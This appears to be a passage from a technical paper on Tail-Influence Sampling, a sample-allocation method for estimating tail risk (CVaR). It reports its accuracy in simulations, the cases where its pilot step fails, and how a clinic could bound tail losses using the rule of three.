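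In a simulated walk along a cliff, with 400 samples per combination, the method's mean squared error was 76% lower than that of complete runs with the same number of simulated steps, and 41% lower than that of sampling in proportion to visits. In an inventory simulation, it was about 70% lower than that of complete runs. The method needed a quarter to a half as many samples as complete runs to reach the same accuracy.

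The pilot does not always improve the estimate. When every combination mattered equally, the error with the pilot was four to five times that of an even split. In reviews of financial calculations by one language model that rarely made mistakes, complete runs and visit-based sampling did better than even the variant that allocates half of the samples by visits. When the probability of a nonzero loss is smaller than the tail share, CVaR is proportional to the mean, so allocating samples specifically for the tail has no advantage.

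Tail-Influence Sampling needs fresh samples from chosen states, which neither a finished log nor a patient can supply. The clinic's nearest equivalent is to randomise treatment among patients in the uncovered contexts, if that is ethical. Suppose these contexts contain 5% of all patients, and 300 of those patients receive the injection with no loss above 75. By the rule of three, at most 1% of this group has a loss above 75, so the group adds at most 0.05 percentage points to G(75) instead of 5. In the fee example, the bound on the 95% CVaR falls from 100 to about 75. Also counting how many of the group's losses exceed 30 and 50 would lower it further.
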